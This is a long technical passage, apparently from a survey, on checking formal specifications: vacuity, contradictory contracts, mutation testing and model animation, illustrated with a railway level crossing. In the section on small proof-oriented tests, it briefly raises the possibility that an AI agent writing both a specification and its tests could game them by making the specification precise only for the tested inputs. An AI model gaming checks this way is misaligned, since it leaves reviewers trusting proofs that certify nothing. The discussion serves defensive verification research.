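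Participants worked without the editing tools that programmers normally use, which was a weakness of the design because such tools might have helped more with the general-purpose languages. Kosar, Carver, Mernik and Sašo Gaberc therefore repeated the experiments with these tools in 2018, and gave each participant only one kind of language. The domain-specific languages kept their advantage in both accuracy and efficiency. The replication removes the most obvious objection to the first study, though it is not fully independent because some of the same researchers ran both.

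The comparison was with ordinary program code, so it doesn't show that Catala is easier to read than a statute or FRETish than a formula. The participants were also programmers. A 2017 experiment by Arne Johanson and Wilhelm Hasselbring tested domain experts instead. Ecologists specified ecosystem simulations and scored roughly 60 per cent more points with a language made for the purpose than with a general-purpose one. But Johanson and Hasselbring had designed the language themselves, and the ecologists wrote specifications rather than looking for errors in somebody else's.

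How much understanding is enough also depends on the purpose. *Comprehension vs. Adoption* (2026) adapts a questionnaire from research of this kind to Neverlang, a tool for building languages. Readers have to identify constructs and choose their correct meaning, and two Neverlang experts agreed that 60 per cent correct answers would show sufficient understanding. That threshold may be sensible for newcomers to a programming tool, but it is too low for a safety auditor, who could meet it while misunderstanding two constructs in five.

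### Probabilistic programs as world models

The languages so far mostly describe what a system should do. A world model also has to describe what might happen, and how likely it is. A *probabilistic program* does this with ordinary calculations and random draws. Here is one for the crossing, with the sensor 1,000 metres up the line:

```
speed   ~ uniform(20, 33)     # metres per second
arrival = 1000 / speed        # seconds
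closing ~ normal(25, 1)       # seconds
late    = arrival < closing
```

The sign ~ means "draw a value at random from". The speed is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 33 metres per second, and the closing time averages 25 seconds with a standard deviation of one second. Running the program many times gives an estimate of how often the barrier closes too late. With these numbers, the barrier almost never closes too late, because even the fastest train takes about 30 seconds to reach it.

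Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that world models written as probabilistic programs may be interpretable by default. This is plausible in comparison with neural networks. A signalling engineer who knows that the new trains travel at 50 metres per second can see that the line giving their speed as 33 is wrong, correct it, and find that the barrier is then late for almost every new train. A neural network has millions of unnamed weights and no such line to correct. This notation is therefore most promising for the false-timing error.

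Other errors are harder to see because no line expresses them. Suppose a railway installs two sensors, and each misses one train in a thousand. A program that draws the two failures separately gives a probability of one in a million that both miss the same train:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

But if half of each sensor's failures come from ice that blocks both at once, the probability that both fail is at least 0.0005, which is 500 times what it would be if the failures were independent. Each line about a sensor is correct, but the program is wrong because it has no line about ice. Unless a line connects the two failures, the program treats them as independent.

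The names in such a program may also mislead. A model learned from data may contain intermediate quantities that engineers have no word for, or use a familiar name for something slightly different. To test the claim that such programs are interpretable, researchers would need to have experts look for planted errors in models of their own field. The nearest evidence is discouraging. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that transparency made people worse at catching large mistakes in the statistical models they tested.

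### Familiar words with exact meanings

The main objection to these languages is that their words are too familiar. Someone who meets an unknown symbol knows that they have to look it up, whereas "after", "upon" and "unless" give no such warning. A requirement for a mechanical lung ventilator, quoted by Farrell and colleagues, shows how far a formal meaning can stray:

when off System shall after 15 minutes satisfy !resumeVentilation

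The exclamation mark means "not". Most people would take the sentence to mean that once the machine has been off for more than 15 minutes, it must not resume ventilation. Mavridou and colleagues define "after 15 minutes" to mean that the response must be false for the whole 15 minutes and true immediately afterwards. Because the response here is a negation, the sentence requires *resumeVentilation* to be true throughout the first 15 minutes and false at the next step. It requires nothing after that, so the machine could resume a moment later. A physician who approved the sentence based on its ordinary English meaning would therefore have approved a different requirement from the formal one.

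Defenders of domain-specific languages can reply that designers fix each definition once and everybody reuses it. Once reviewers learn what "after" means in FRETish, they can apply that meaning to every later requirement, whereas in plain English the word's meaning may change from one sentence to the next. Specialists can also examine a shared definition far more thoroughly than they could each new formula.

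Railway interlocking, the logic that stops signals and points from sending trains into each other's path, is the best example of a domain-specific language serving expert readers. Linh Vu, Anne Haxthausen and Jan Peleska presented a language for it in 2014. Signalling engineers describe a station with a track layout and a table, both of which the field had long used. The table lists, for each route, which points must be set and which other routes conflict with it. A program then generates the model of the station and the safety conditions, such as that two trains never occupy the same section of track. Specialists write the general conditions once, and the signalling engineers check only the facts about their own station, which they know best. The reported evidence for the method consists of verified stations and includes no tests with readers.

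The reply works less well where each project needs new terms. Chakraborty and colleagues found that "valid", "accurate", "correct" and "safe" had different meanings in the dressing robot's requirements, and that some depended on others. For example, a value had to be both valid and accurate to count as correct, but FRET could not express that relationship. The team also had to repeat the same two-stage recovery procedure in several requirements and edit each copy whenever they clarified a point. Mu-FRET, an extension of FRET, lets writers define such a passage once and refer to it elsewhere. However, a mistake in a shared definition affects every requirement that uses it, just as a mistake in Catala's date library could have affected every benefit calculated with it.

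A stable definition helps only readers who remember it, as the logic students' mistakes with "until" show. Designers might do better to avoid everyday words whose formal meaning differs, for example by writing "becomes true" instead of "upon" and "at some moment within" instead of "within". The sentences would be clumsier, but a signalling engineer who reads "the barrier shall be down at some moment within 25 seconds" has a reason to ask whether it must stay down afterwards.

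## Automatic checks for empty, contradictory and weak specifications

A program can search the formal text for possible errors. For a level crossing, it can detect a rule that holds only because no train ever arrives in the model, assumptions that contradict each other, or a specification that still holds after someone deletes part of the controller. The overlap and coverage checks for tables are checks of this kind, applied to one table at a time. A person still has to decide whether each finding is an error, because the program cannot determine what the railway's operators want the crossing to do.

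### Vacuous passes

Let M be a model of the whole system, φ a specification that M satisfies, and ψ a part of φ. φ[ψ ← x] is the formula that results from replacing ψ with x in φ. ψ *does not affect* φ in M if M satisfies φ[ψ ← x] for every x. M satisfies φ *vacuously* if at least one part of φ does not affect φ in M.

No verifier can try every x, but Ball and Kupferman's *Vacuity in Testing* describes a shortcut. An occurrence of ψ is positive if it is under an even number of negations and negative if it is under an odd number. The left side of an arrow counts as negated, because train → down means ¬train ∨ down. If ψ is positive, making it true at more moments can only make φ easier to satisfy. The constant *false* is true at no moment, so it is the hardest replacement, and a model that passes with *false* in place of ψ also passes with any other replacement. For a negative occurrence,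 the hardest replacement is *true*. The verifier therefore needs only one extra run per occurrence to check whether the model passes with every x.

In the level-crossing property G(train → down), *down* is positive. Replacing it with *false* gives

G(train → false), which means the same as G(¬train)

The verifier now checks whether the crossing stays free of trains forever. Under the no-train error this new formula holds, so the original property passed vacuously. The engineer wants the formula to fail, as it does in a correct model, where the verifier produces a sequence of events in which a train reaches the crossing.

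The other part, *train*, is negative. Replacing it with *true* gives G(down), which passes if the barrier is down at every moment. The check can therefore also expose a controller that keeps the road closed, but only if the barrier is down from the start. If the barrier starts open and takes 25 seconds to close, G(down) fails and the check does not detect the problem.

The shortcut is unreliable when the same part occurs with both polarities. Suppose an engineer means to write a rule about the barrier but types G(down → down), which is true of every barrier. Replacing one occurrence at a time gives G(down) and G(¬down). Both are false for a barrier that moves, so the check does not detect the mistake. Replacing both occurrences together gives G(x → x), which reveals the mistake because it holds for every x.

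But replacing both occurrences of a subformula with the same constant can make a real restriction look empty. The formula G(down → X down) requires a barrier that is down to stay down, yet it becomes trivially true if *true* or *false* replaces both occurrences of *down*. The check therefore has to consider a replacement x that changes over time, such as one that is true now and false at the next step. Ball and Kupferman write this as ∀x. φ[ψ ← x], where x replaces the subformula ψ in φ and may take any pattern of values.

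Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's laboratory in Haifa gave the first formal treatment of vacuity in 1997, for a restricted class of formulas. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended it to a much larger class in 1999, and Roy Armoni and colleagues introduced the version with ∀x in 2003. Ball and Kupferman note that detecting vacuity for linear temporal logic is in the same complexity class as ordinary model checking.

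Beer's team reported that typically 20 per cent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that such passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the environment. The 20 per cent figure summarises one laboratory's experience with hardware and does not come from a controlled study. "Always" is also too strong for later practice, since *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuity as a problem.

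A vacuous pass can be harmless. For example, a railway might use one specification for all its crossings, including a rule for a second train that follows closely behind the first. On a branch line that admits only one train at a time, this rule passes vacuously. The verifier can report that no second train ever comes, but someone who knows the line has to judge whether a second train should be possible.

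Some specifications are vacuous in every system, so a program can detect the fault before anyone has built a model. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* proves that these are the specifications that one can change into a simpler formula with the same meaning. If an engineer writes

G(train → down) ∧ G(down)

the first half adds nothing, because a barrier that is always down is also down for trains. A reviewer who sees the shorter version, G(down), is more likely to notice that the specification closes the road.

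### Contradictory assumptions

In logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so if the assumptions behind a proof cannot all be true together, a verifier can prove any statement from them, including false ones.

*Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) gives an example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A search function has been specified but not yet written. Under its contract, the function must return a position strictly between a start and an end position, and the value sought must be at that position. The calling program searches the list [42, 43] for 47 between positions 0 and 1. No whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the contract is impossible to satisfy, and Dafny therefore accepts the false claim that the value found is 45. By default it gives no warning. Allowing the function to return the start or end position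 would not fix this call, because 47 isn't in the list.

A common way to detect such contradictions is a *smoke test*. The tool inserts the statement "assert false" at various points in the program and tries to prove it. If a proof succeeds, either the assumptions at that point are contradictory or the program can never reach it.

The model with the no-train error isn't contradictory as a whole, because an empty railway line satisfies all its conditions. A tool that checks only whether the model permits any behaviour would therefore find nothing wrong. A tool can catch the error by inserting "assert false" at the point where a train is on the crossing, which tests G(¬train), the same formula that the vacuity check produced.

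Tomb and Joshi use a method that takes less computation and gives more information. They label each assumption, statement and goal, and the solver behind Dafny returns a list of the labels used in the proof. If the goal isn't on the list, the assumptions alone were enough to produce a contradiction. If an assumption isn't on the list, the goal was proved without it.

Their example of an unneeded assumption is a binary search, which looks for a value by repeatedly halving a sorted list. The tool reports the precondition that the list is sorted as unnecessary. The search does need a sorted list to find the value, but the contract has no postcondition about the result. Dafny therefore only proves that the program never reads outside the list, which is true whether or not the list is sorted. An engineer who followed the warning literally would delete the precondition instead of adding the missing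 postcondition.

The tool produced 707 warnings on four Dafny code bases, three of them from Amazon Web Services or the Dafny project and one not public. About three quarters concerned redundant assumptions or assertions. The most serious finding was a contradiction in Dafny's own background axioms, which caused 69 of the warnings. Another 31 came from deliberate proofs by contradiction. On the one project where Tomb and Joshi could compare the methods, smoke testing gave 2,897 warnings and the new method gave 78. A short list matters for an audit because a person has to read it. The method can still miss gaps, since the solver may list facts that the proof did not need.

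Contradictions can also come from a part of the system that nobody thought to review. CertiK, which audits blockchain software, verified a function that sets up a new digital currency and gives its owner the right to create coins. To test the specification, the auditors replaced the line that stores this right with one that destroys it. The prover still reported success, and it even accepted the postcondition "false".

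The cause was one line in a library's specification. Because of a technical limitation, the line stated that a certain address was always 0, but the auditors' function required it to be 0x1234. The prover concluded that the function always stopped with an error, so any statement about what held after it finished was trivially true. A check for contradictory assumptions reported the problem only when the auditors also configured the prover to treat a function that always fails as a contradiction. They now use both settings routinely, but warn that the settings miss some inconsistencies.

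Developers of AI tools have started to add such checks. *KAPILOT* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that write specifications for low-level Rust code. After each successful verification, the system checks that the preconditions don't contradict each other. If they do, no input can meet them all, so the proof is worthless because it would succeed whatever the function did.

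### Specifications that no system can meet

A specification is *satisfiable* if at least one sequence of events obeys it. It is *realizable* if some controller can obey it whatever the environment does. The difference matters at the crossing, because the controller commands the barrier but not the trains.

Suppose the specification requires the barrier to stay fully open until the sensor reports a train, and to be fully closed when the train arrives. The new trains reach the crossing 20 seconds after the sensor reports them, but the barrier takes 25 seconds to close. The specification is satisfiable, since both rules hold if no train ever comes, but it isn't realizable, because no controller can obey both once a train does come. A realizability checker would report this before anyone wrote a controller, provided the model contained the correct travel time. With the false figure of 30 seconds,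 the specification is realizable and the checker would miss the conflict.

For program contracts, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, define the corresponding fault by counting outputs. For each input x that meets the precondition, let A(x) be the set of outputs that the postcondition permits. The contract is

- *infeasible* if A(x) is empty for some x,
- *weak* if A(x) has more than one member for some x, and
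- *strong* if A(x) has exactly one member for every x.

The search function's contract is infeasible because it permits no output when the two positions are adjacent. If a working program passes verification, its contract must be feasible, because the program's outputs are among those permitted. Infeasible contracts are therefore most dangerous when the code is unwritten or outside the proof, and the verifier assumes the contract holds without checking the code against it.

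### Mutation coverage

CertiK's auditors found their error by deliberately breaking the program. *Mutation* tools automate this by making many copies of a program or model, each with one small change, and running the verifier on every copy. If a changed copy, or *mutant*, fails verification, some property depends on the changed part. If it passes, the specification may not constrain that part.

Model checkers can apply the same idea to single states. Ball and Kupferman describe a definition in which a specification covers a state if changing the value of a variable there makes the specification false. They recommend this check even after a successful vacuity check, because behaviour that the specification's author left out has probably also escaped the attention of the designer, who is often the same person.

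This is the most useful automatic check for the missing-requirement error. For example, a controller may correctly lower the barrier for each train and raise it afterwards, while its specification contains only the property G(train → down). A mutant that never lowers the barrier fails, but one that never raises it passes, so the tool reports that no property depends on raising the barrier. An engineer can then add the missing rule, which makes the second mutant fail.

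The method works here because the controller does something that the specification doesn't ask for. If the controller also lacked the instruction to raise the barrier, there would be nothing to delete. The vacuity check would then help only if the barrier was down from the start. Neither check can find behaviour that is missing from both the specification and the model. The published models of WPA2 left out key installation, so a tool could not have produced a mutant that installed the key twice.

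A surviving mutant can be a false alarm, because some changes make no difference to what the program does. Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, applied 40 kinds of change to 794 Dafny programs, examined 284 of the survivors by hand, and found five specifications from real projects that were too weak. No general method can recognise every mutant that behaves the same as the original program, so a reviewer has to look at survivors one by one.

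Even a mutant that behaves differently may be acceptable. A controller that lowers the barrier two seconds sooner than necessary satisfies G(train → down), and a railway may have no reason to forbid it.

### The late-barrier and false-timing errors

The late-barrier formula, G(train → F down), usually survives the vacuity check. Replacing *down* with *false* gives G(¬train) again, which fails because trains do come. Replacing *train* with *true* gives G(F down), which requires the barrier to come down infinitely often. If the model allows trains to stop coming, this fails too, and the check finds no problem. If the model guarantees that trains keep coming forever, G(F down) passes. The tool then reports that *train* makes no difference, which suggests that the formula doesn't tie the barrier to any particular train.

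Whether mutation exposes the error depends on which changes the tool makes. If it only deletes instructions, it will produce a controller that never lowers the barrier, which fails the specification as it should. A tool that also delays instructions will produce a controller that lowers the barrier a minute late, and the error is exposed because that mutant passes.

Changing the specification instead of the system may work better. Amaral and colleagues describe an earlier tool, IronSpec, that replaces a specification with a stronger one and checks whether the program still passes. For the crossing, this would mean replacing "F down" with "down". The existing design passes the stronger version because its barrier closes before the train arrives. An engineer would learn from this that the formula requires less than the design provides. In a trial on 14 Dafny methods, this technique found two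 faulty specifications.

None of these checks can find the false-timing error. They compare formal texts with each other or with altered copies, and a model with 30 seconds is as consistent as one with 20. In the 30-second model, the barrier closes in time, trains arrive, and every part of the property affects whether it holds. Changing 30 to 20 makes the property fail, so an auditor can see that the proof depends on this number. But the same change would make the property fail even if 30 were correct, so someone still has to find out how fast the trains are.

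### Testing a postcondition with right and wrong answers

Program contracts can also be checked against examples, because people can often write down an input and its correct output even when they can't write a good postcondition. Lahiri uses such examples to define two measures of a specification. A specification is *sound* with respect to a set of tests if it accepts the correct output of every test. Its *completeness* is the share of deliberately altered outputs that it rejects. A postcondition that accepts everything is sound but has a completeness of zero.

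His main example is a postcondition that GPT-4 wrote for a program that returns the common elements of two lists. It requires every element of the result to be in both lists, and the result to contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers had rated it as strong. Suppose the lists are [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], so that the correct result is [2, 3]. These invented outputs show what the experts missed:

| Output | Correct? | Original postcondition | Corrected postcondition |
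|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] | yes | accepts | accepts |
| [2, 5] | no | rejects | rejects |
| [2, 2] | no | rejects | rejects |
| [2] | no | accepts | rejects |
| [ ] | no | accepts | rejects |

The original specification is sound on this test, but it rejects only two of the four wrong outputs, so its completeness is 50 per cent. An empty list satisfies it for any input, because an empty list has no elements that could break the condition. Lahiri's correction replaces "if an element is in the result, it is in both lists" with "an element is in the result if and only if it is in both lists".

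The score depends on the choice of wrong outputs. If every wrong output had been a list with an extra element, such as [2, 3, 5], the original postcondition would have received a perfect score. Lahiri therefore wants the alterations to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make. The method needs no program, so engineers can use it before writing any code. In the same evaluation, it found three wrongly labelled specifications and two inconsistent ones with copying errors, all of which the human labellers had missed.

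Amaral and colleagues use the same postcondition to illustrate mutation. Deleting the block that adds elements to the result leaves a program that always returns an empty list, but Dafny still verifies it.

Silva and colleagues show that a contract is weak by giving a certificate that anyone can check. It consists of a second program that satisfies the same contract and an input on which the two programs give different answers. In one example, the original program computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. The contract is labelled "strong" in the benchmark, but its postcondition requires only that the answer is not negative. A program that always returns 0 therefore also passes verification, although the original program returns 462 for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and steps of at most 1.

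Silva and colleagues certify that a contract is strong by having Dafny prove that it permits at most one output for each input. Among 218 hand-labeled contracts, they found 20 with wrong labels, and 19 of these were weak contracts labeled strong. People judging specifications in signal temporal logic made the same kind of mistake, accepting some that allowed a loss.

A contract that is weak in this sense can still be a good one. The corrected postcondition for common elements is also weak, since it permits both [2, 3] and [3, 2], but that is intended if the user doesn't care about the order. A certificate of weakness proves that the contract leaves a choice open, and a person has to decide whether it should.

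### Small proof-oriented tests

*Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (Swamy and Lahiri, April 2026) describes tests that examine the specification as well as the code. A *small proof-oriented test* calls a verified function on a small input and requires the verifier to prove what the result will be, using only the function's specification and not its code. If the specification is too vague to determine the result, the proof fails.

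For a sorting function, the test supplies the list [3, 1, 2] and asserts that the result is [1, 2, 3]. The specification requires the result to be in order and contain the same elements as the input. Only [1, 2, 3] meets both requirements, so the proof succeeds. The proof also establishes that sorting takes at most three comparisons, the limit n(n − 1)/2 for n = 3. A reader who cannot follow the formal definitions of "in order" and "same elements" can still judge whether [1, 2, 3] is the right answer.

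Swamy and Lahiri applied the method to AutoCLRS, a library in which AI agents had implemented and verified the algorithms of a standard textbook. Agents also wrote the tests, found gaps in the specifications of eight algorithms, and judged the other 44 precise enough. Swamy and Lahiri reviewed the tests and found them useful, but they warn against assuming the specifications of those 44 are correct, because a small test may not check every part of a specification.

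One gap was in the specification of a hash table, a structure that stores items in a fixed number of slots. The table's insert function returns *true* if it stores the item and *false* if it does not. The specification described both outcomes but did not state when an insertion may fail, so a function that always refused would have satisfied it. The test inserted one item into an empty table with three slots and then searched for it. The search could not be proved to find the item, because the specification allowed the insertion to fail. Swamy and Lahiri remark that manual reviewers easily miss gaps like this in the description of errors.

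The gap in the specification of Prim's algorithm was more serious. The algorithm finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network, but the postcondition covered only the shape of the output and a few boundary values. In a test on a triangle with links of weight 1, 2 and 3, the verifier could not prove that the result was the correct one, the two lightest links. After the agents repaired the specification over several rounds, the verifier could prove that the result contains those two links and has a total weight of 3.

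A precise specification can still fail a test. Even the sorting example needed a separate lemma, a few lines long, to show that [1, 2, 3] is the only ordered arrangement, and without it the proof might have failed. An agent that writes both the specification and the tests could also cheat by producing a specification that is precise only for lists of three elements. Swamy and Lahiri had not seen this happen, but they suggest having different agents write the specification and the tests, and hiding the tests from the agent that writes the proofs.

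### Verified programs without a specification

The simplest check is whether a verified program has any functional specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) applies such a check to an existing method for generating verified code. In this method, the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 writes a program in Dafny, and the system translates it into Python once it passes verification. The test covered ten attempts at each of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval.

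The verifier accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, or 99.1 per cent. Vempaty and colleagues then checked whether each accepted program had at least one postcondition that referred to a definition in a separate specification file. Only 1.9 per cent did, another 3.4 per cent had postconditions without such a reference, and the remaining 94.7 per cent had no postconditions. On two harder sets of problems, the shares with such a reference were 2.7 and 2.3 per cent.

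For programs with no postcondition, the verifier had proved properties such as termination, but not that the program computes the right answer. The file did contain the expected answers, but in statements that Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks only when the program runs. The postconditions are probably missing largely because the example in the prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from the original method, has none either.

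They also warn that their check measures structure and does not prove that a specification is vacuous. For example, the postcondition "result = 2 × x", written beside the code, completely specifies a program that doubles a number, but it fails the check because it refers to nothing in a separate file. A postcondition that names a separate definition passes even if that definition is true of every output. The 1.9 per cent therefore does not fully support the claim in the paper's title. The 94.7 per cent is the stronger finding, since a program with no postcondition has no stated result to prove.

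Vempaty and colleagues' own system rejects any program that fails the check, and they used it to find out how much a reference guarantees. On two sets of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11 per cent) and 229 of 1,545 (15 per cent) gave wrong answers in hidden tests. One likely cause is a specification that permitted the wrong answer, but the translation from Dafny or the tests could also be at fault.

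In the larger set, 1,316 programs passed every hidden test. Vempaty and colleagues checked these further, including by comparing the precondition with a reference version and running the postcondition on right and wrong outputs, much as Lahiri proposes. Only 535 programs passed all of these checks. The other 781 failed at least one, even though they had proofs.

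## Checking a model by running it and by generated examples

A signalling engineer who can't read logic can still judge a sequence of events, such as a train arriving while the barrier is up. Several kinds of tool turn a formal text into such sequences. An animator steps through a model's behaviour, a model finder generates examples of what a specification permits, and a trace checker compares a model with recordings of the real system.

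### Animation in ProB

ProB is an animator and model checker for B, Event-B and several other formal languages. The models it runs consist of variables, which hold the current state, and events, which change it. Each event has a *guard*, a condition that must be true before the event can happen. Here is a small version of the level crossing without any times:

| Event | Guard | Effect |
|---|---|---|
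| Sensor reports train | train is away | train is approaching |
| Barrier closes | train is approaching, barrier is up | barrier is down |
| Train enters | train is approaching | train is on the crossing |
| Train leaves | train is on the crossing | train is away |
| Barrier opens | train is away, barrier is down | barrier is up |

ProB begins in the initial state, with the train away and the barrier up. It evaluates every guard and lists only the events that can happen, here just "sensor reports train". When the expert chooses that event, ProB computes the next state and lists "barrier closes" and "train enters". The expert chooses again, or steps back and tries the other option. ProB can also choose events at random, as *Tool-Assisted Multi-Facet Analysis of Formal Specifications (Using Alelier-B and ProB)* (2009) describes.

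An expert who now chooses "train enters" gets a train on an open crossing. This happens because this version of the model leaves out the 30 and 25 seconds that make the sequence impossible, not because the design is faulty. Experts' objections will often be about simplifications like this one, and the modeller then has to decide whether it matters.

The no-train error is much easier to notice when running the model than when reading it on paper. ProB never offers "sensor reports train" or "train enters", so an expert who wants to see a train pass can tell that none ever comes without combining two conditions from different pages.

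Many experts still find a list of variables hard to read, so ProB can show the state as a picture. Its component VisB takes a drawing and a "glue file" that links parts of the drawing to the model. In a model of a car's lights, for example, the glue file colours the front right indicator orange when the lamp is on, light orange when it is off during blinking, and white when the indicator is not in use. Clicking on part of the drawing can trigger an event. *Animation, Verification and Visualisation of Prolog Transition Systems with ProB* (2026) demonstrates this with a chessboard on which the user right-clicks a piece to choose from its available moves. A chess player could spot a missing or illegal move without knowing the modelling language.

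### A railway specification and its errors

In 2017, researchers at the University of Düsseldorf and engineers at the signalling company Thales used ProB on a new European train control concept called Hybrid Level 3. Hybrid Level 3 divides each stretch of track that has a train detector into shorter virtual sections, so trains can follow each other more closely. The controller uses detectors and radio reports to classify each section as free, occupied, unknown (it may hold a train that isn't reporting) or ambiguous (it holds a reporting train and perhaps something else).

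The official document contained a table of rules for changing a track section's status and a set of worked scenarios. The team translated the rules into B and stepped through the scenarios in ProB. In one scenario, a section should have become "free" after a train passed, but in the animation it became "unknown". The rule tested the timer for the wrong stretch of track instead of the timer for the stretch behind the train.

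The team also modelled the physical trains and showed their real positions alongside the controller's view. This revealed a dangerous sequence that a picture of the controller's view alone would not have shown. A train loses radio contact, keeps moving within its permission and ends up in a section that the controller considers free. The controller could then send another train into the same section.

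The team reported more than 30 problems to the document's authors, who corrected many of them in two new versions. Some were ambiguities the team noticed while writing the model, so the total doesn't show how many problems animation alone found. The team said the picture helped them find mistakes quickly and let a railway expert test the model directly. The model controlled real trains in a field demonstration, but the team did not prove it correct.

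Railway experts rarely have ProB installed or know how to use it, so *Generating interactive documents for domain-specific validation of formal models* (Vu, Happe and Leuschel, 2024) presents a way to export models as web pages. One kind of page replays a fixed sequence of events. In projects that followed the Hybrid Level 3 study, modellers emailed such pages to railway experts, choosing sequences that were critical or that they suspected contained errors. The other kind lets experts choose their own events and comment on each step, but it works only for part of the B language.

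Two experts can also view the same sequence in different pictures. Vu and colleagues show an aircraft's landing gear in two pictures, one of the hydraulic circuit and one of the wheels and doors. A hydraulics engineer can record a retraction in the first, and a colleague can replay it in the second to check that the doors open before the wheels move. The article demonstrates this workflow and measures how fast the exported models run, but that speed doesn't indicate how many errors the experts would catch.

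### Prototypes of medical devices

PVSio-web does something similar for models written for PVS, an interactive theorem prover. A designer takes a photograph of a device, marks its buttons and displays, and connects them to the model. A nurse can then press the buttons on the screen and see how the model responds.

In *Using PVSio-web to demonstrate software issues in medical user interfaces*, Masci, Oladimeji and colleagues modelled nine commercial devices from six manufacturers and identified 30 design problems. On one device, someone who types 100.1 gets 1,001, because the device ignores the decimal point without warning. On others, a value raised past its maximum jumps to the minimum, or a value lowered past its minimum jumps to the maximum. This kind of jump had already harmed patients. A safety notice for an insulin pump described users who had accidentally programmed the largest possible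 dose, and one patient had a severe drop in blood sugar.

Formal analysis found these problems, and the prototypes then made them understandable to clinicians. This is evidence that a prototype can communicate a known fault, which is easier than helping a clinician discover one. Masci and colleagues confirmed that the faults were in the devices, not the models, by generating sequences of key presses from each model and trying them on the real device. When the model and the device disagreed, either the model lacked a condition or the device had a coding error.

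Prototypes have also helped people check the models themselves. In *Verification Templates for the Analysis of User Interface Software Design*, Harrison, Masci and Campos found a simulated infusion pump valuable for testing the assumptions in their model and for discussing results with nurses and device trainers. *Evaluation of Formal IDEs for Human-Machine Interface Design and Analysis* (2017) describes cockpit experts from Airbus pressing the buttons of a simulated control panel to assess its accuracy. These experts knew the device, so they could notice a wrong response from memory, which they couldn't do for a device that doesn't exist yet.

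### Examples generated from a specification

Animating a good controller does not reveal a weak specification. If the crossing's controller raises the barrier after every train, an expert watching it has no reason to suspect that the specification also permits a barrier that stays down. A *model finder* can help because it generates examples of anything the specification permits, including behaviour the present design would never produce. Alloy, the language Zave used to examine Chord, includes a model finder, and its examples are called instances.

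Suppose the tool describes three moments at the crossing and uses only the property G(train → down). At each moment, *train* and *down* can combine in four ways, and the property forbids one, a train with the barrier not down. That leaves 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 instances. In one of these, the barrier is down at all three moments and there is never a train, which exposes the missing-requirement error. But the tool may show many others first. For larger specifications, *Exploring Scenario Exploration* warns that an ordinary search may take an arbitrarily large number of steps to reach the instance that reveals a problem.

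To give users better instances, *Aluminum* (Nelson, Saghafi and colleagues, 2013) changes Alloy to show only minimal ones, which contain nothing that the specification doesn't require. Users can then add a fact and see what follows. The minimal instance for the crossing has no trains and an open barrier. If the user adds a train at the second moment, the tool must also close the barrier at that moment, which explains the rule well. However, it won't show a closed barrier without a train unless the user asks for one, because the property never requires it.

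A maximal instance, which makes as much true as possible, doesn't reveal the missing requirement either. It has a train on the crossing at every moment and the barrier always down, as it should be.

In *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output*, Danas, Nelson and colleagues (2017) tested whether people are helped by minimal and maximal instances, sets of constraints that contradict each other, and explanations of why a fact holds in an instance. These outputs often misled users, and the mathematical properties that made them attractive to researchers caused some of the confusion. Danas and colleagues call their work preliminary, and their participants included students rather than experienced auditors. Related crowd-sourced experiments, reported in *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research*, found that minimal counterexamples helped in some cases and did harm in others.

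Showing people what a specification forbids may work better. For the crossing, this could be a picture of a train and an open barrier, labelled "not allowed". Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Cognitive Principles*, found that such negative instances helped in certain settings, while the effect of showing several instances at once was less clear. Negative instances also make up for a weakness of ordinary ones. Nelson, Danas and colleagues (2017), in *The Power of ‘‘Why’’ and ‘‘Why Not’’*, point out that a single scenario shows what is possible but leaves the user to guess what is necessary. For example, a picture of a closed barrier and a passing train looks the same whether the specification requires the barrier to be closed or only permits it.

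### A trace on which two formulas disagree

If there are two candidate specifications, a tool can look for behaviour that one permits and the other forbids. For the late-barrier error, the candidates are

A = G(train → down) and B = G(train → F down)

Any trace that satisfies A also satisfies B, because if the barrier is down whenever there is a train, then it is also down "now or at some later time". A trace that distinguishes the formulas must therefore satisfy B and violate A.

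To break A, the trace needs a moment at which *train* is true and *down* is false. To satisfy B, it then needs a later moment at which *down* is true. Two moments are enough:

| Moment | *train* | *down* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false |
| 2 and after | false | true |

A tool can now add the world model and turn this into a sequence that an engineer would recognise. The barrier still takes 25 seconds to close, but the tool leaves open when the controller starts to lower it:

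| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Sensor reports a train |
| 20 | Barrier starts to close |
| 30 | Train enters the crossing |
| 35 | Train leaves the crossing |
| 45 | Barrier is fully closed |

The engineer only has to decide whether this trace should be allowed. It obviously shouldn't, which rules out B. A tool that used the existing controller would not have found this trace, because that controller closes the barrier in time.

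TiCoder, an experimental programming assistant, applies the same idea to program code. It uses a language model to generate several versions of a program, then finds inputs on which they give different results. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the result could be [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one 2, or [1, 3, 4], which drops every repeated number. TiCoder shows the user a proposed result, the user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined", and the tool discards the versions that are inconsistent with the answer.

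In one study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84 per cent of the time with TiCoder and 40 per cent without it, and they reported a lower mental load with it. The gain was far larger than in the second STL study, where people had to draw their own example paths and feedback on those paths made no significant difference. A likely reason is that TiCoder finds the revealing example, so the person only has to answer a small question about it.

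However, the two results aren't directly comparable, because TiCoder also removes and reorders the candidate programs after each answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better suggestions rather than better judgement. The study was small, used short benchmark problems, and tested programmers judging code. It would be worth repeating with signalling engineers judging temporal logic.

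The method can also catch an error only if at least one candidate doesn't share it. If every candidate contains "F down", no trace will separate them on that requirement. The tool may never show the user a trace in which the road stays closed if no candidate requires the barrier to rise. People often misread formulas in the same way, so even independent authors may agree on the wrong one.

### Comparing a model with recorded behaviour

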